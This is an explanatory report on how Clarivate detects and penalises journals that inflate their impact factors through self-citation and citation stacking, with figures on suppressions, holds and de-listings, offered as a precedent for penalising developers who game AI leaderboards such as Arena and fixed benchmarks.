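# Journal suppression and de-listing for citation manipulation as a precedent for penalising gamed AI leaderboards

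## What are an impact factor and an AI leaderboard, and why are they gamed?

The Journal Impact Factor (JIF) measures how often researchers cite a scholarly journal's recent contents. Clarivate, a data company that owns the Web of Science citation database, calculates it and publishes it each June. Some journals have raised their factor artificially, mostly by citing themselves or by trading citations with other journals. When a journal's citations look distorted, Clarivate may withhold its impact factor for a year (suppression) or, in some cases, remove the journal from its indexes (de-listing).

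An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, most often of the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its operator, the organisation that runs it, either gives every model the same test or collects votes from users. Developers, the companies and groups that build the models, have found ways to game these rankings too. Clarivate has penalised journals for long enough that leaderboard operators might learn from its successes and failures. How much they can learn depends first on what the two kinds of ranking measure and how people use the results.

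### How the impact factor works

The factor is a simple ratio. For 2025, the year covered by the June 2026 release, Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives it as:

$$\text{JIF}_{2025} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{number of articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

Citations to editorials and letters count in the impact factor's numerator, but only articles and reviews ("citable items") count in the denominator, so a much-cited editorial raises the factor without adding to the denominator. The citing work can be a journal article, a book or a conference paper, and it can come from the journal itself. Since its 2025 release, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers.

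If a journal published 100 citable items in 2023 and 2024 and received 200 citations to them in 2025, its 2025 impact factor is 200/100, or 2.0. If half of those citations came from the journal itself, excluding them lowers the impact factor to 1.0. A journal of this size publishes about 50 articles a year, so it could gain the extra 100 citations by asking for two more references per article, which is a small request to make of an author who wants to be published. Some self-citation is legitimate, because a journal in a small speciality may have published much of the work that its authors need to cite.

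Clarivate also ranks journals by impact factor within subject categories, where a difference of one point can change a journal's rank considerably. Its guide gives an example category of ten journals with factors from 1.8 down to 0.5. If the invented journal joined them with a factor of 2.0, it would rank first. With a factor of 1.0, it would tie for seventh out of eleven and fall into the third of four quartiles.

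### The database, the index and the yearly report

All of this comes from the Web of Science Core Collection, a database of six indexes, four of them for journals. The best known is the Science Citation Index Expanded (SCIE), which has one counterpart for the social sciences and another for the arts and humanities. The fourth, the Emerging Sources Citation Index, is an entry tier. According to Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*, in-house editors check each journal against 24 quality criteria, and a journal that meets them enters the Emerging Sources index. A journal that also meets four citation impact criteria can enter the SCIE or one of its two counterparts.

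The Journal Citation Reports (JCR) are a separate product, a yearly snapshot of the database with the impact factors and rankings. The 2026 edition has figures for 22,643 journals in 254 categories, according to Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026). A journal in any of the four journal indexes can receive an impact factor if Clarivate indexes it in full. If the impact of a journal in the SCIE declines, it may move down to the Emerging Sources index. This is an ordinary reclassification, and the journal remains eligible for an impact factor.

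A journal with too many self-citations normally loses its impact factor for one year. Clarivate still indexes its articles in the Science Citation Index Expanded (SCIE), and readers can still look up its figures for earlier years. *The positive case for suppression* (2020) explains this policy. It is a guest post by the editor in chief of the Web of Science on Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions and research misconduct.

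Clarivate's editors de-list a journal, removing it from the Core Collection, when it no longer meets the quality criteria, which include peer review and the make-up of the editorial board as well as citations. The publisher must then normally wait at least two years before resubmitting the journal, according to Clarivate's *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process*. In a post on the 2016 impact factors, Clarivate described suppression as a statistical analysis and continued coverage as "a separate editorial decision".

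Suppression and de-listing are linked. According to that post, every suppression triggered an automatic editorial re-evaluation, while under the 2026 guide a suppressed journal may face one. A suppressed journal can therefore stay in the index, but de-listing soon removes the impact factor too, because the JCR draw on the Core Collection.

### Who relies on impact factors

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the impact factor to help them choose journals for the original Science Citation Index. Librarians still use it similarly, to decide which journals to buy. Its other uses have higher stakes. Authors use it to choose where to submit papers. Hiring and promotion committees at many universities check the impact factors of the journals a candidate has published in, because that is quicker than reading the papers, and some funders have judged applicants in the same way.

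Clarivate advises against this last practice. In its 2026 announcement, it describes the journal-level figures as a way to evaluate journals, not individual researchers or articles. The advice has had limited effect. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that many institutions treat the impact factor as an indicator of a journal's quality, and that losing it can harm a journal's authors as well as the journal.

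A high impact factor tends to reinforce itself. It brings a journal more submissions, so the editors can pick better papers, which attract more citations. It also helps the journal financially. Libraries hesitate to cancel subscriptions to highly ranked journals, and a journal that charges authors a fee for each article can attract more paying authors or charge them more.

### Two kinds of leaderboard

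*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks, the tests or procedures that produce a leaderboard's scores, by where their questions come from and by who or what judges the answers. Most widely used leaderboards belong to one of two types.

In the first type, every model answers the same fixed set of questions, a program compares the answers with a key, and the score is usually the percentage correct. The tests vary widely in size. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model, then scored those models on 20 benchmarks. One of these, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Another, AIME 2026, has 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

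Fixed tests are cheap to run, and anyone with access to the model and the questions can repeat them. Their weakness, as Chiang and colleagues pointed out, is that the questions stay the same. The questions may eventually turn up in the text that developers use to train their models, a problem known as contamination. Also, much of what people ask a chatbot to do, such as drafting a letter of complaint, has no answer key.

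The second type relies on users' votes. The main example is Arena, now a company, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types in any question and receives answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then sees the names. Votes cast when the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it goes on the leaderboard.

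### From votes to ratings

Arena has to turn votes on pairs of models into one ranking of them all. It does so with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each AI model receives a rating, $R$, and the chance that a user prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A computer then finds the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. The scale comes from chess. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023) launched the site with the Elo system, which adjusts a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits human players, whose skill changes, but most AI models stay the same once they are finished. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, gave this as a reason in a later update (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023) for moving to Bradley–Terry,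 which treats all the votes at once and ignores their order. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

Only the difference between two models' ratings matters, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. The formula converts these differences into expected shares of the vote as follows.

| Rating gap | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
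| 24 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The second and third rows are real cases. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Arena's overall ranking for 16–22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. At those scores, the first model would win about 51 votes in 100 against the second and 53 against the seventh. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. The summary rightly advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties, although a numbered list can make them look like real differences.

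*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, names two of the method's assumptions, that the comparisons are an unbiased sample and that preferences are transitive. If users prefer A to B and B to C, the method infers that they would prefer A to C, even if A and C have never been compared. If either assumption fails, the ratings can mislead even when every voter is honest. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) adds that when one model is stronger at programming and another at prose, a single rating per model may not reproduce the win rates across such categories.

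The two types of leaderboard can rank the same models differently. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, progress on the fixed tests and ratings from human votes mostly rose together (a correlation of 0.73), yet the model with the best score on the AIME problems came eighth of ten in the human vote. Voters also chose the longer of two answers in 72% of the votes that had a winner. The study had only ten models, all trained from the same base, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial models. Still, neither a voter's preference nor a match with the answer key is quite the same as usefulness. Arena's default ranking now adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

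### Who relies on leaderboards

Developers use leaderboards while building their models as well as to advertise them. LMArena, as Arena was then called, said that users' votes had already changed how developers train their models and which ones they release. The company has an interest in making this claim, but its customers' spending supports it. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

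Outside the laboratories, leaderboards help people who have to choose among dozens of models and cannot test them all, such as businesses buying access to a model, programmers building on one, and journalists and investors trying to work out who is ahead. A high rank gives a developer publicity in the week of a launch, when it is most useful, and a claim to make to customers. For a small or new developer, it may be the only evidence of quality that strangers will accept. The financial value of a high rank is hard to estimate because it usually comes with a new and better model, which would have won some of those customers anyway.

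### Why both attract gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Citations are a stand-in for a journal's influence on research, and test scores and votes are a stand-in for how well a model will serve its users. A stand-in works tolerably well while nobody has much reason to interfere with it. When careers and sales depend on the number, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which often isn't improving the journal or the model.

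Some ways of gaming these scores can take very little effort. Two added references per article doubled the invented journal's impact factor. A model gains ten percentage points on AIME by memorising the answers to three problems it would otherwise have got wrong. On Arena, a model that wins 51 votes in 100 against an equal opponent, instead of 50, gains about seven rating points, which was the gap between first and second place in that November week.

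People can do these things without thinking they are cheating. An editor who recommends the journal's own articles to authors may sincerely believe they are the best on the subject. A developer who trains a chatbot to write the kind of answer that voters like may think this makes the chatbot better, and will sometimes be right. Clarivate does not try to judge motive when it suppresses a journal. Its editor in chief told readers of Retraction Watch that a distorted pattern of citations misrepresents the links between articles, whatever the reason for it.

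## How does Clarivate detect and penalise citation manipulation?

Clarivate decides once a year which journals to suppress, after a statistical check on the past year's citations. It can de-list a journal at any time, after its own editors have re-evaluated the journal.

Clarivate uses a statistical check to find citation distortion, its term for citation patterns outside the normal range for journals in the same subject category. A journal may cite itself unusually often. A "donor" journal may also cite a "recipient" journal unusually often, which Clarivate calls citation stacking.

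### Testing for self-citation

Clarivate starts with the numerator of the impact factor and works out what share of those citations came from the journal itself. The denominator stays the same when the self-citations come out, so if they make up a share $s$ of the numerator:

$$\text{JIF without self-citations} = (1 - s) \times \text{JIF}$$

A journal with 92% self-citations would keep less than a tenth of its impact factor.

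Clarivate then ranks all the journals in each category twice, with and without self-citations, and records each journal's shift in rank as a percentage. Every journal loses its self-citations in the second ranking, so a journal that cites itself about as much as the journals ranked near it should keep roughly the same rank. The invented journal's fall from first to seventh out of eleven is a shift of 55%, assuming that the other ten journals had no self-citations.

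Clarivate also measures self-citation in both directions. The incoming share is the proportion of the citations a journal receives that come from the journal itself, and the outgoing share is the proportion of the references in its articles that cite the journal. The two can differ widely. If the invented journal publishes 50 articles a year with 40 references each, its 100 self-citations are half of its impact factor numerator but only 5% of its 2,000 outgoing references. A small journal that outsiders rarely cite can have a high incoming share even if its authors do nothing unusual, whereas a high outgoing share means that its authors cite the journal heavily.

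### The journals suppressed in 2025

Clarivate publishes the main figures behind each suppression. Its *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 journals, 16 suppressed for self-citation and four for stacking. Its announcement of the following year's edition, *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026), gives no count of suppressed journals.

The table shows seven of the 16 self-citation cases. The third column comes from the formula above.

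| Journal | Self-citations in the numerator | Impact factor left without them | Shift in category rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Education (Mediaobrazovanie) | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| Russian Journal of Physical Chemistry B | 79% | 21% | 40% |
| Advances and Applications in Discrete Mathematics | 75% | 25% | 29% |
| Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering | 64% | 36% | 43% |
| Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures | 52% | 48% | 13% to 29% |
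| Lobachevskii Journal of Mathematics | 49% | 51% | 35% |
| Vestnik St Petersburg University, Mathematics | 49% | 51% | 27% |

A journal's share of self-citations poorly predicts how many places it gained from them. Media Education had almost twice the share of the Lobachevskii Journal of Mathematics, yet both moved by 35%. When self-citations are removed, a journal falls behind the competitors whose impact factors lie between its old value and its new one. A journal that loses half its citations can therefore drop many places if many competitors have similar impact factors, but only a few if it already ranks low.

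The same journal's self-citations can affect its rank more in one category than in another. Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures belongs to four categories. Its self-citations shifted its rank by 13% in materials characterisation and testing, but by 29% in multidisciplinary materials science.

When Clarivate suppresses a journal, it withholds the journal's main impact factor, its five-year impact factor and its Immediacy Index, which measures how often researchers cite articles in the year they come out.

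### Testing for citation stacking

The self-citation tests don't detect editors who raise their journals' impact factors by citing each other's journals, because neither journal's self-citation rate rises. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog about academic publishing, the first known "citation cartel", as such groups are informally called, dates to 2012 and involved four biomedical journals. A group of Brazilian journals came to light in 2013, when Thomson Reuters still owned the impact factor. These cases led to the rule against stacking, and later cases turned up in soil science, bioinformatics and business.

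To find stacking, Clarivate has to examine journals in pairs. Let $N$ be the recipient's impact factor numerator and $D$ all the citations that the donor gave the recipient during the year. Some of those went to articles from the two years that count for the impact factor, and $d$ is their number. The two figures that Clarivate publishes for each pair are then:

$$\text{share of numerator} = \frac{d}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{concentration} = \frac{d}{D}$$

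In 2025, Applied Organometallic Chemistry supplied 17% of the numerator of Chemical Methodologies, with a concentration of 87%. So for every 1,000 citations in the recipient's numerator, 170 came from the donor, which cited the recipient about 195 times in total. In the other pair, Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution supplied 31% of the numerator of the Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology, with a concentration of 83%.

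The concentration matters because researchers with a real interest in a journal's subject will normally cite some of its older articles. If nearly all the citations are to articles from the two years that count toward the impact factor, they may have been made to raise it. Clarivate does not suppress new journals for stacking, because they have no older articles to cite.

Clarivate also considers what share of the recipient's citations come from the donor, and looks for the individual items responsible. These may be non-scholarly pieces in the donor journal, or pieces that cite almost nothing but the recipient. A single long article can be enough to get a journal suppressed. In 2018, two journals on the history of economics lost their impact factors after a third journal published a survey of recent work in their small field.

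The figures are also easy to misread. The head of the company that publishes Chemical Methodologies told Retraction Watch (2025) that 17% of the donor journal's citations had gone to his journal. In Clarivate's table, 17% is the share of citations to his journal that came from the donor. The share of the donor's own references that went to his journal could be far smaller, especially if the donor is large.

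Getting 17% of its citations from one other journal raised the recipient's impact factor by about a fifth (1/0.83 is 1.20). The smallest share in the self-citation cases was 49%, which by the same calculation nearly doubled the journal's impact factor. Clarivate seems to tolerate a much smaller share of citations from a single outside journal than from the journal itself. That is reasonable if, as seems likely, most journals cite themselves to some extent and few get a sixth of their citations from one other journal.

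A recipient can also have several donors. The Scholarly Kitchen's account of the 2018 list includes the journal Liver Cancer, which got 40% of its impact factor numerator from Digestive Diseases and 23% from Oncology. Without those citations, its impact factor would have been little more than a third as high.

### What changed in 2020

Until 2020, Clarivate concentrated on extreme outliers because, it says, serious self-citation was rare and easy to see. It revised its method for self-citation after new kinds of problematic citation network appeared.

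The earlier analysis covered only incoming citations, and the revised method added outgoing references. Clarivate also used to compare each journal with the rest of its JCR edition, which could be as broad as all of the sciences. It now compares journals within their subject categories, because citation habits differ between disciplines. It also began to consider how much a journal's self-citations distort the wider citation network.

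Clarivate suppressed 33 journals for self-citation that year, compared with 14 in 2018. Retraction Watch reported in *Major indexing service sounds alarm on self citations by nearly 50 journals* (2020) that self-citations made up at least 25% of the references in all 33. The invented journal's 5% is well below that level, even though self-citation doubled its impact factor. When a journal receives few citations, a small increase in self-citation can raise its impact factor a great deal while barely changing the share of its references that are self-citations.

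### Public criteria and secret thresholds

Clarivate names the measures it uses but does not publish the cut-off values. It explained in *A Refresher Course on JCR Journal Suppression Policies*, its post on the 2016 impact factors, that publishing the thresholds would help people game them. For example, if editors knew that suppression began at 45%, they could safely aim for 44%.

Outsiders can partly infer the undisclosed cut-offs from the published figures. In mathematics in 2025, self-citations of 49% and a rank shift of 27% were enough for suppression, so the cut-offs in that category were no higher than that and may have been much lower. An editor can therefore see that these levels are dangerous without learning how much lower would be safe. From Clarivate's point of view, that is probably the most useful amount for an editor to know.

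The Scholarly Kitchen worked backwards from earlier lists of suppressed journals and concluded that the thresholds were extremely high. A year before, The Scholarly Kitchen (2017) had described a soil science journal that escaped suppression even though its impact factor had risen fivefold, moving it from tenth place to first. Clarivate responded that the journal did not meet all the conditions, which suggests that a journal has to exceed several thresholds at once. More than one journal had helped inflate this one's impact factor, and a test that examines each donor journal separately is less likely to flag any of them. The 2020 revision concerned self-citation, so it did not necessarily close this gap.

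### Suppression without a finding of fault

Clarivate states in its slides on *JCR suppression policy 2020* (2020) that the impact factor must not be "either inadvertently influenced or purposefully gamed". The company does not judge motive, so the remedy is the same in both cases. In 2024, a spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the company did not accuse the suppressed journals of wrongdoing (*Seventeen journals lose impact factors for suspected citation manipulation*, 2024). A year earlier, a representative commenting on Retraction Watch's *Truly devastating* (2023) denied that suppression was a punishment. Nandita Quaderi, editor in chief of the Web of Science, has compared suppression to the retraction of a paper, which corrects the scholarly record and is not bad in itself.

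This policy lets Clarivate check more than 20,000 journals at once with a statistical test. To prove that an editor had manipulated citations, it would need emails, witnesses or a confession for each journal. The policy probably also lowers the risk of a lawsuit, since a statement that 92% of a journal's counted citations came from the journal itself is much easier to defend than a charge of dishonesty.

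The disadvantage is that a journal with an innocent explanation loses its impact factor just as a journal in a citation cartel does. Clarivate says this is not a punishment, but that will not much comfort the journal's authors if their universities look only at the impact factor.

Clarivate's treatment of donors is also hard to explain as a correction. In both 2018 and 2025, it suppressed the donors as well as the recipients. A recipient's impact factor is misleading because it includes the suspect citations, but citations to another journal add nothing to the numerator of the donor's own factor. Withholding the donor's factor makes more sense as a penalty meant to deter. There is good reason for such a penalty, since without one an editor could do favours for a friend's journal at no risk.

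### Notice, appeals and the one-year term

Clarivate tells publishers about a suppression before the annual release and sets a deadline for appeals. This gives it a chance to correct a mistake before it publicly harms a journal. In 2018, however, a commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen complained that the editors of the history of economics journals had received no advance notice. Clarivate can also correct mistakes later. In July 2020, it announced that it had reversed two suppressions.

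An appeal must rest on data, and Clarivate's guide rules out "unsupported assertions". Since the original decision made no claim about motive, a publisher gains little by denying an improper one. In 2025, Wiley appealed on behalf of Applied Organometallic Chemistry and told Retraction Watch that its internal investigation had found no integrity issues. That finding, even if correct, does not change the number of citations. A publisher would have a better chance by showing that Clarivate had miscounted the citations or that they were normal for the field.

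The penalty lasts one year because the analysis covers one year's data. The numerator of the next impact factor includes only citations from the next year, so earlier self-citations no longer count. A journal that corrects its citation patterns can therefore regain an impact factor at the following release. However, the 2025 list says Clarivate will restore a journal's metrics once the anomalous patterns are resolved, so a journal whose patterns persist can lose its impact factor again.

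### Expressions of concern

When Clarivate finds a suspicious pattern that none of its suppression tests covers, it can publish an editorial expression of concern, which warns users to examine the data behind a journal's impact factor. The journal keeps its impact factor, but Clarivate monitors the journal more closely and may suppress or de-list it later.

The company first did this in 2018, for five journals whose citation anomalies it noticed after finishing that year's report. It suppressed four of them the following year, and all five were back in the JCR by mid-2020. It did so again in 2020, for journals whose self-citations were concentrated in particular articles or periods. Quaderi told Retraction Watch that a journal's overall self-citation rate would not reveal such patterns. For example, most of a journal's articles could cite it at an ordinary rate while a handful cite it dozens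 of times each.

An expression of concern lets Clarivate respond to a new form of citation manipulation without inventing a penalty after the fact, and gives the company time to develop a proper test for it.

### Holds and de-listing

The editorial procedure is slower and relies more on judgement. Clarivate describes it in *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection*. Its editors monitor indexed journals against the 24 quality criteria, and since 2023 AI tools have helped them decide which to re-evaluate first. Concerns can also come from researchers or trusted public sources. In March 2026, for example, Clarivate put the International Journal of Surgery on hold a week after Retraction Watch published an investigation of its citation practices.

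If a first look suggests the concerns are valid, the editors place the journal on hold. Clarivate stops indexing its new articles and marks it "on hold" in the Master Journal List, the public register of the journals it covers. The journal may still receive an impact factor meanwhile, with a notice attached, if Clarivate has indexed everything the journal published in the two years covered by the denominator.

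When the re-evaluation ends, the editors either lift the hold and index the articles they had left out, or de-list the journal. In the most serious cases, they may also remove its older articles from the database.

Clarivate describes a hold as neutral and not as a presumption of misconduct, but it de-lists about 85% of the journals it puts on hold. This doesn't necessarily mean that the editors prejudge these cases, because they screen out weaker complaints before placing a hold. Even so, an author who sees that a journal is on hold would be wise to assume that it will probably be de-listed.

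Holds last around six weeks on average, but some go on much longer. Bioengineered, a Taylor & Francis journal with suspected links to paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers), spent about a year on hold before Clarivate de-listed it in May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Clarivate says it may need more time when a publisher is cooperating and has begun to correct the problems. A long hold leaves authors unsure whether the Web of Science will ever include their new articles.

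De-listing also lasts much longer than suppression, because the publisher must wait two years before resubmitting the journal. If Clarivate de-lists a journal in May 2025, the publisher cannot resubmit it until May 2027. If the editors accept it that year and index its two previous years, as they usually do for a new entrant, its next impact factor will appear in June 2028. A journal that Clarivate suppressed in June 2025 could regain its impact factor in June 2026.

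### Rewarding publishers who correct the record

Under an exception introduced in 2024, Clarivate may keep a journal in the index or shorten its embargo if the publisher investigates citation manipulation promptly and openly and corrects the scholarly record.

Clarivate promises not to penalise journals for retractions, because doing so would encourage publishers to stay silent when they find fraudulent papers. Retracting papers is already expensive and embarrassing. In most cases, Clarivate expects to see some retractions before it lifts a hold or takes a journal back. Heliyon, a very large journal that Clarivate had put on hold in September 2024, returned to full indexing after retracting more than 650 articles, as Retraction Watch reported in *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*.

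Unlike the statistical check, this approach depends on the publisher's cooperation. Clarivate's editors can see citations, but they can't easily tell who reviewed a paper or whether its data are real. The publisher has most of that evidence, and one of the few ways Clarivate can get it is to offer better terms to publishers that investigate thoroughly.

### Removing citations to and from retracted papers

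Clarivate can also correct an impact factor without penalising anyone, as it does when it excludes citations to and from retracted papers. It can do this because retractions are publicly recorded, and since 2022 it has used Retraction Watch's database to identify them. No comparable record shows which of a journal's self-citations are excessive, so Clarivate would have to decide for itself how many to remove.

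The Clarivate guide uses two imaginary journals to show how excluding citations that involve retracted papers changes the impact factor. A small journal with 10 citable items and 10 citations has an impact factor of 1.0, which falls to 0.8 if two of the citations are excluded. A large journal with 1,015 items and 4,810 citations loses four citations, and its factor stays at 4.7.

The change affected only 1% of journals in 2025, and none of them lost its impact factor as a result. Clarivate presented it as a precaution. Retracted papers make up only 0.04% of those in the Web of Science, but the retraction rate had recently risen to about 0.2%, and Quaderi wanted to act before such citations could cause widespread distortion.

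Reese Richardson, who studies citation data, told Retraction Watch that the rule could discourage journals from retracting papers. Retracted papers stay in the denominator even though citations to them no longer count. Suppose both of the small journal's lost citations were to one retracted article of its own. Removing that article from the denominator too would give 8/9, or about 0.9, instead of 0.8. The difference is small and would usually vanish in rounding for a large journal, but a small journal that retracted several papers would notice it. The rule also works against Clarivate's promise not to penalise journals for retractions.

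## How well has the enforcement against journals worked?

Clarivate suppresses very few journals. In 2025 it withheld the impact factors of 20 of 22,249 journals, or about one in 1,100, according to *【学科服务动态(2025年第四期)】2025年度《期刊引证报告》更新解读* (2025), a guide to that year's Journal Citation Reports from Zhongnan University of Economics and Law Library. Retraction Watch (2024) gave the counts for the previous five years.

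| JCR release | Journals suppressed | What Clarivate changed that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 | Revised its test for self-citation |
| 2021 | 10 | – |
| 2022 | 3 | Defined a new offence, "self-stacking" |
| 2023 | 4 | – |
| 2024 | 17 | Added 7,200 journals to the report |
| 2025 | 20 | Excluded citations to and from retracted papers |

Deterrence probably explains some of the drop from 33 to three. But 2020 was the first year of the revised self-citation test, and a new test tends to catch the most journals in its first year because it picks up those that have been citing themselves excessively for a long time. Some of their editors will have reformed afterwards, while others may only have learned roughly how much self-citation the test allowed.

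A Clarivate spokesperson attributed part of the 2024 rise to the 7,200 journals added from the Emerging Sources index and the arts and humanities. The 2025 list fits that explanation, since 11 of its 20 journals were in the Emerging Sources index and the other nine were in the SCIE. All 33 journals suppressed in 2020 were among the roughly 12,000 established journals that had impact factors at the time. Suppressions among established journals therefore fell by almost three quarters in five years, from 33 to nine.

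The yearly totals are so small that one publisher's journals can noticeably affect them. Three of the 17 journals suppressed in 2024 belonged to Edizioni Minerva Medica. The mix of offences also changes sharply from year to year. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported that six of the 17 lost their impact factors for self-citation, compared with 16 of the 20 in 2025.

We can't infer the amount of manipulation from these counts, because they depend so heavily on Clarivate's threshold. Retraction Watch reported that in 2020 the Journal of Cleaner Production had more than 11,000 self-citations among some 47,000 references. That was just under 25%, and the journal received an expression of concern but kept its impact factor. Every journal that Clarivate suppressed that year had a rate of at least 25%, so a slightly lower threshold would have included the Journal of Cleaner Production.

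Scopus, a rival database owned by the publisher Elsevier, uses a different threshold. It flags a journal for review when its self-citation rate is at least twice that of its peers, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reverse engineering JCR's self citation citation stacking thresholds* (2017). That rule would flag many more journals, though a flag only starts a review.

The definitions also change, so a count from 2022 covers conduct that a count from 2020 does not. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2022* (2022) introduced the term self-stacking for a journal in which particular articles concentrate citations heavily on the journal's own recent papers. In 2020, Clarivate could only express concern about that pattern.

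### What journals do after a suppression

A better test of the penalty is whether the suppressed journals change. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant who writes for The Scholarly Kitchen, followed 16 journals that lost their impact factors for self-citation in the 2013 edition. On average, self-citations had made up 70% of the citations behind their impact factors. That average was 37% in the first year after the journals returned, 26% in the second and 24% in the third.

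That is a large change, because a self-citation rate of 70% more than triples a journal's impact factor, while a rate of 24% raises it by a little under a third. After three years, only one of the 16 journals, the Law Library Journal, was back at its old level of 90%.

Davis had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Clarivate's predecessor picked these journals because they were extreme in a particular year, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But chance is unlikely to explain self-citation averaging 70%, or a decline that went on for three years. More seriously, the figures cover only self-citation, so a journal would appear to have improved even if its editor had stopped asking authors to cite it and begun trading citations with a colleague.

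Authors in the Law Library Journal's field may also have few journals to cite, which no penalty could fix. When Clarivate suppressed another library journal, Library Hi Tech, in 2024, that journal's publisher told Retraction Watch that authors in library science have this problem.

Suppression also prompts publishers to investigate. After Clarivate published its 2024 list, Elsevier said it was reviewing the articles that Clarivate had highlighted in its journals and might retract some. A year later, Retraction Watch reported that Springer Nature was investigating five journals and that the editor of the Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering had promised stricter checks on citations. But Robert Mendelsohn, who edits Climate Change Economics, said in 2024 that Clarivate had given the journal a year to change its practices and that the journal would not change its citation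 policies.

The penalty has much less effect on journals that stay below the limits. In a comment on Davis's article, someone who manages several journals wrote that they were looking for ethical ways to increase self-citation, because a competitor had two or three times as much and had overtaken them in the rankings. Davis was more worried by the soil science journal that had quintupled its impact factor without being suppressed. The European Geosciences Union had documented how the journal's editor pressed authors for citations, yet Clarivate later celebrated the journal as one of the world's most influential. Davis feared that editors would conclude that coercion was acceptable in moderation.

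### What a hold costs a journal

A journal can shrink sharply before Clarivate reaches a decision, as Heliyon did. It published more than 11,000 articles in 2023 and 17,000 in 2024. Clarivate put it on hold in September 2024. Output fell to around 3,000 articles in 2025, a drop of more than 80%, and the journal had published only a little over 500 in 2026 when the hold ended on 14 May, according to Retraction Watch.

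The hold does not account for all of this decline. Researchers whose universities count only indexed papers had an obvious reason to submit elsewhere. But over the same period the journal was auditing its past articles for compromised peer review, irregular authorship and manipulated citations, and it introduced a new screening tool for submissions. Having found hundreds of bad papers, it would probably have accepted fewer new ones even without Clarivate's hold. Annual article counts don't show how much of the decline came from fewer submissions and how much from more rejections.

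Submission numbers and acceptance rates would show why Heliyon's output fell, and its output over the next two years might too. If output recovers now that Clarivate indexes the journal again, the hold was probably keeping authors away, but if it stays near 3,000 papers, stricter editing is the likelier cause.

The audit was a substantial result, leading to 1,197 notices, including 687 retractions, 317 corrections and 80 expressions of concern. The journal said the problems affected about 3% of everything it had published in 12 years. A one-year suppression would have put far less pressure on the publisher to do that work, since Clarivate would have kept indexing the journal.

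Enforcement harmed honest authors too. Anyone who published in Heliyon in early 2025 waited more than a year for the paper to appear in the Web of Science. Clarivate put Cureus, another very large journal, on hold in the same month as Heliyon and de-listed it in October 2025.

The largest demonstration of the effects of de-listing came in March 2023, when Clarivate removed nearly 20 journals published by Hindawi, which Wiley had bought two years earlier. Paper mills had placed huge numbers of fraudulent articles in Hindawi journals. Wiley retracted thousands of articles and then dropped the Hindawi name. Here too, the scandal would have driven authors away even without the loss of indexing.

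### How the International Journal of Surgery escaped detection

The International Journal of Surgery was put on hold in March 2026, after its impact factor had benefited for years from citations that authors were told to include. The journal's publisher printed this requirement in the instructions to authors.

Riaz Agha, a plastic surgeon in London, founded the International Journal of Surgery in 2003 and built a group of surgery journals around it. He and his colleagues also wrote guidelines for reporting surgical research, which they published in the journal: SCARE for case reports, PROCESS for case series and STROCSS for cohort studies. Authors who submitted to any journal in the group had to follow the relevant guideline and cite it, as Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* described.

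Citations to a guideline published in 2020 count towards a journal's impact factor only for 2021 and 2022. Agha's group updated its guidelines every two years, so a new edition was ready whenever an old one stopped counting.

Lokman Meho, a bibliometrician at the American University of Beirut, calculated that three guideline papers added 3.4 points to the journal's impact factor in 2022, when it peaked at 15.3. The papers received 1,185 citations that year. Together, these figures imply that the journal had about 350 citable items and 5,300 counted citations, about 22% of which went to the three papers. The journal ranked second in surgery, behind JAMA Surgery at 16.9.

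Two COVID-19 reviews that Agha and colleagues published in the journal in 2020 added another five points. Without all five papers, the impact factor would have been 6.9. COVID-19 reviews from 2020 could attract many citations without coercion, so those five points are not in themselves evidence of it, but they show how much a few papers can raise a leading journal's impact factor.

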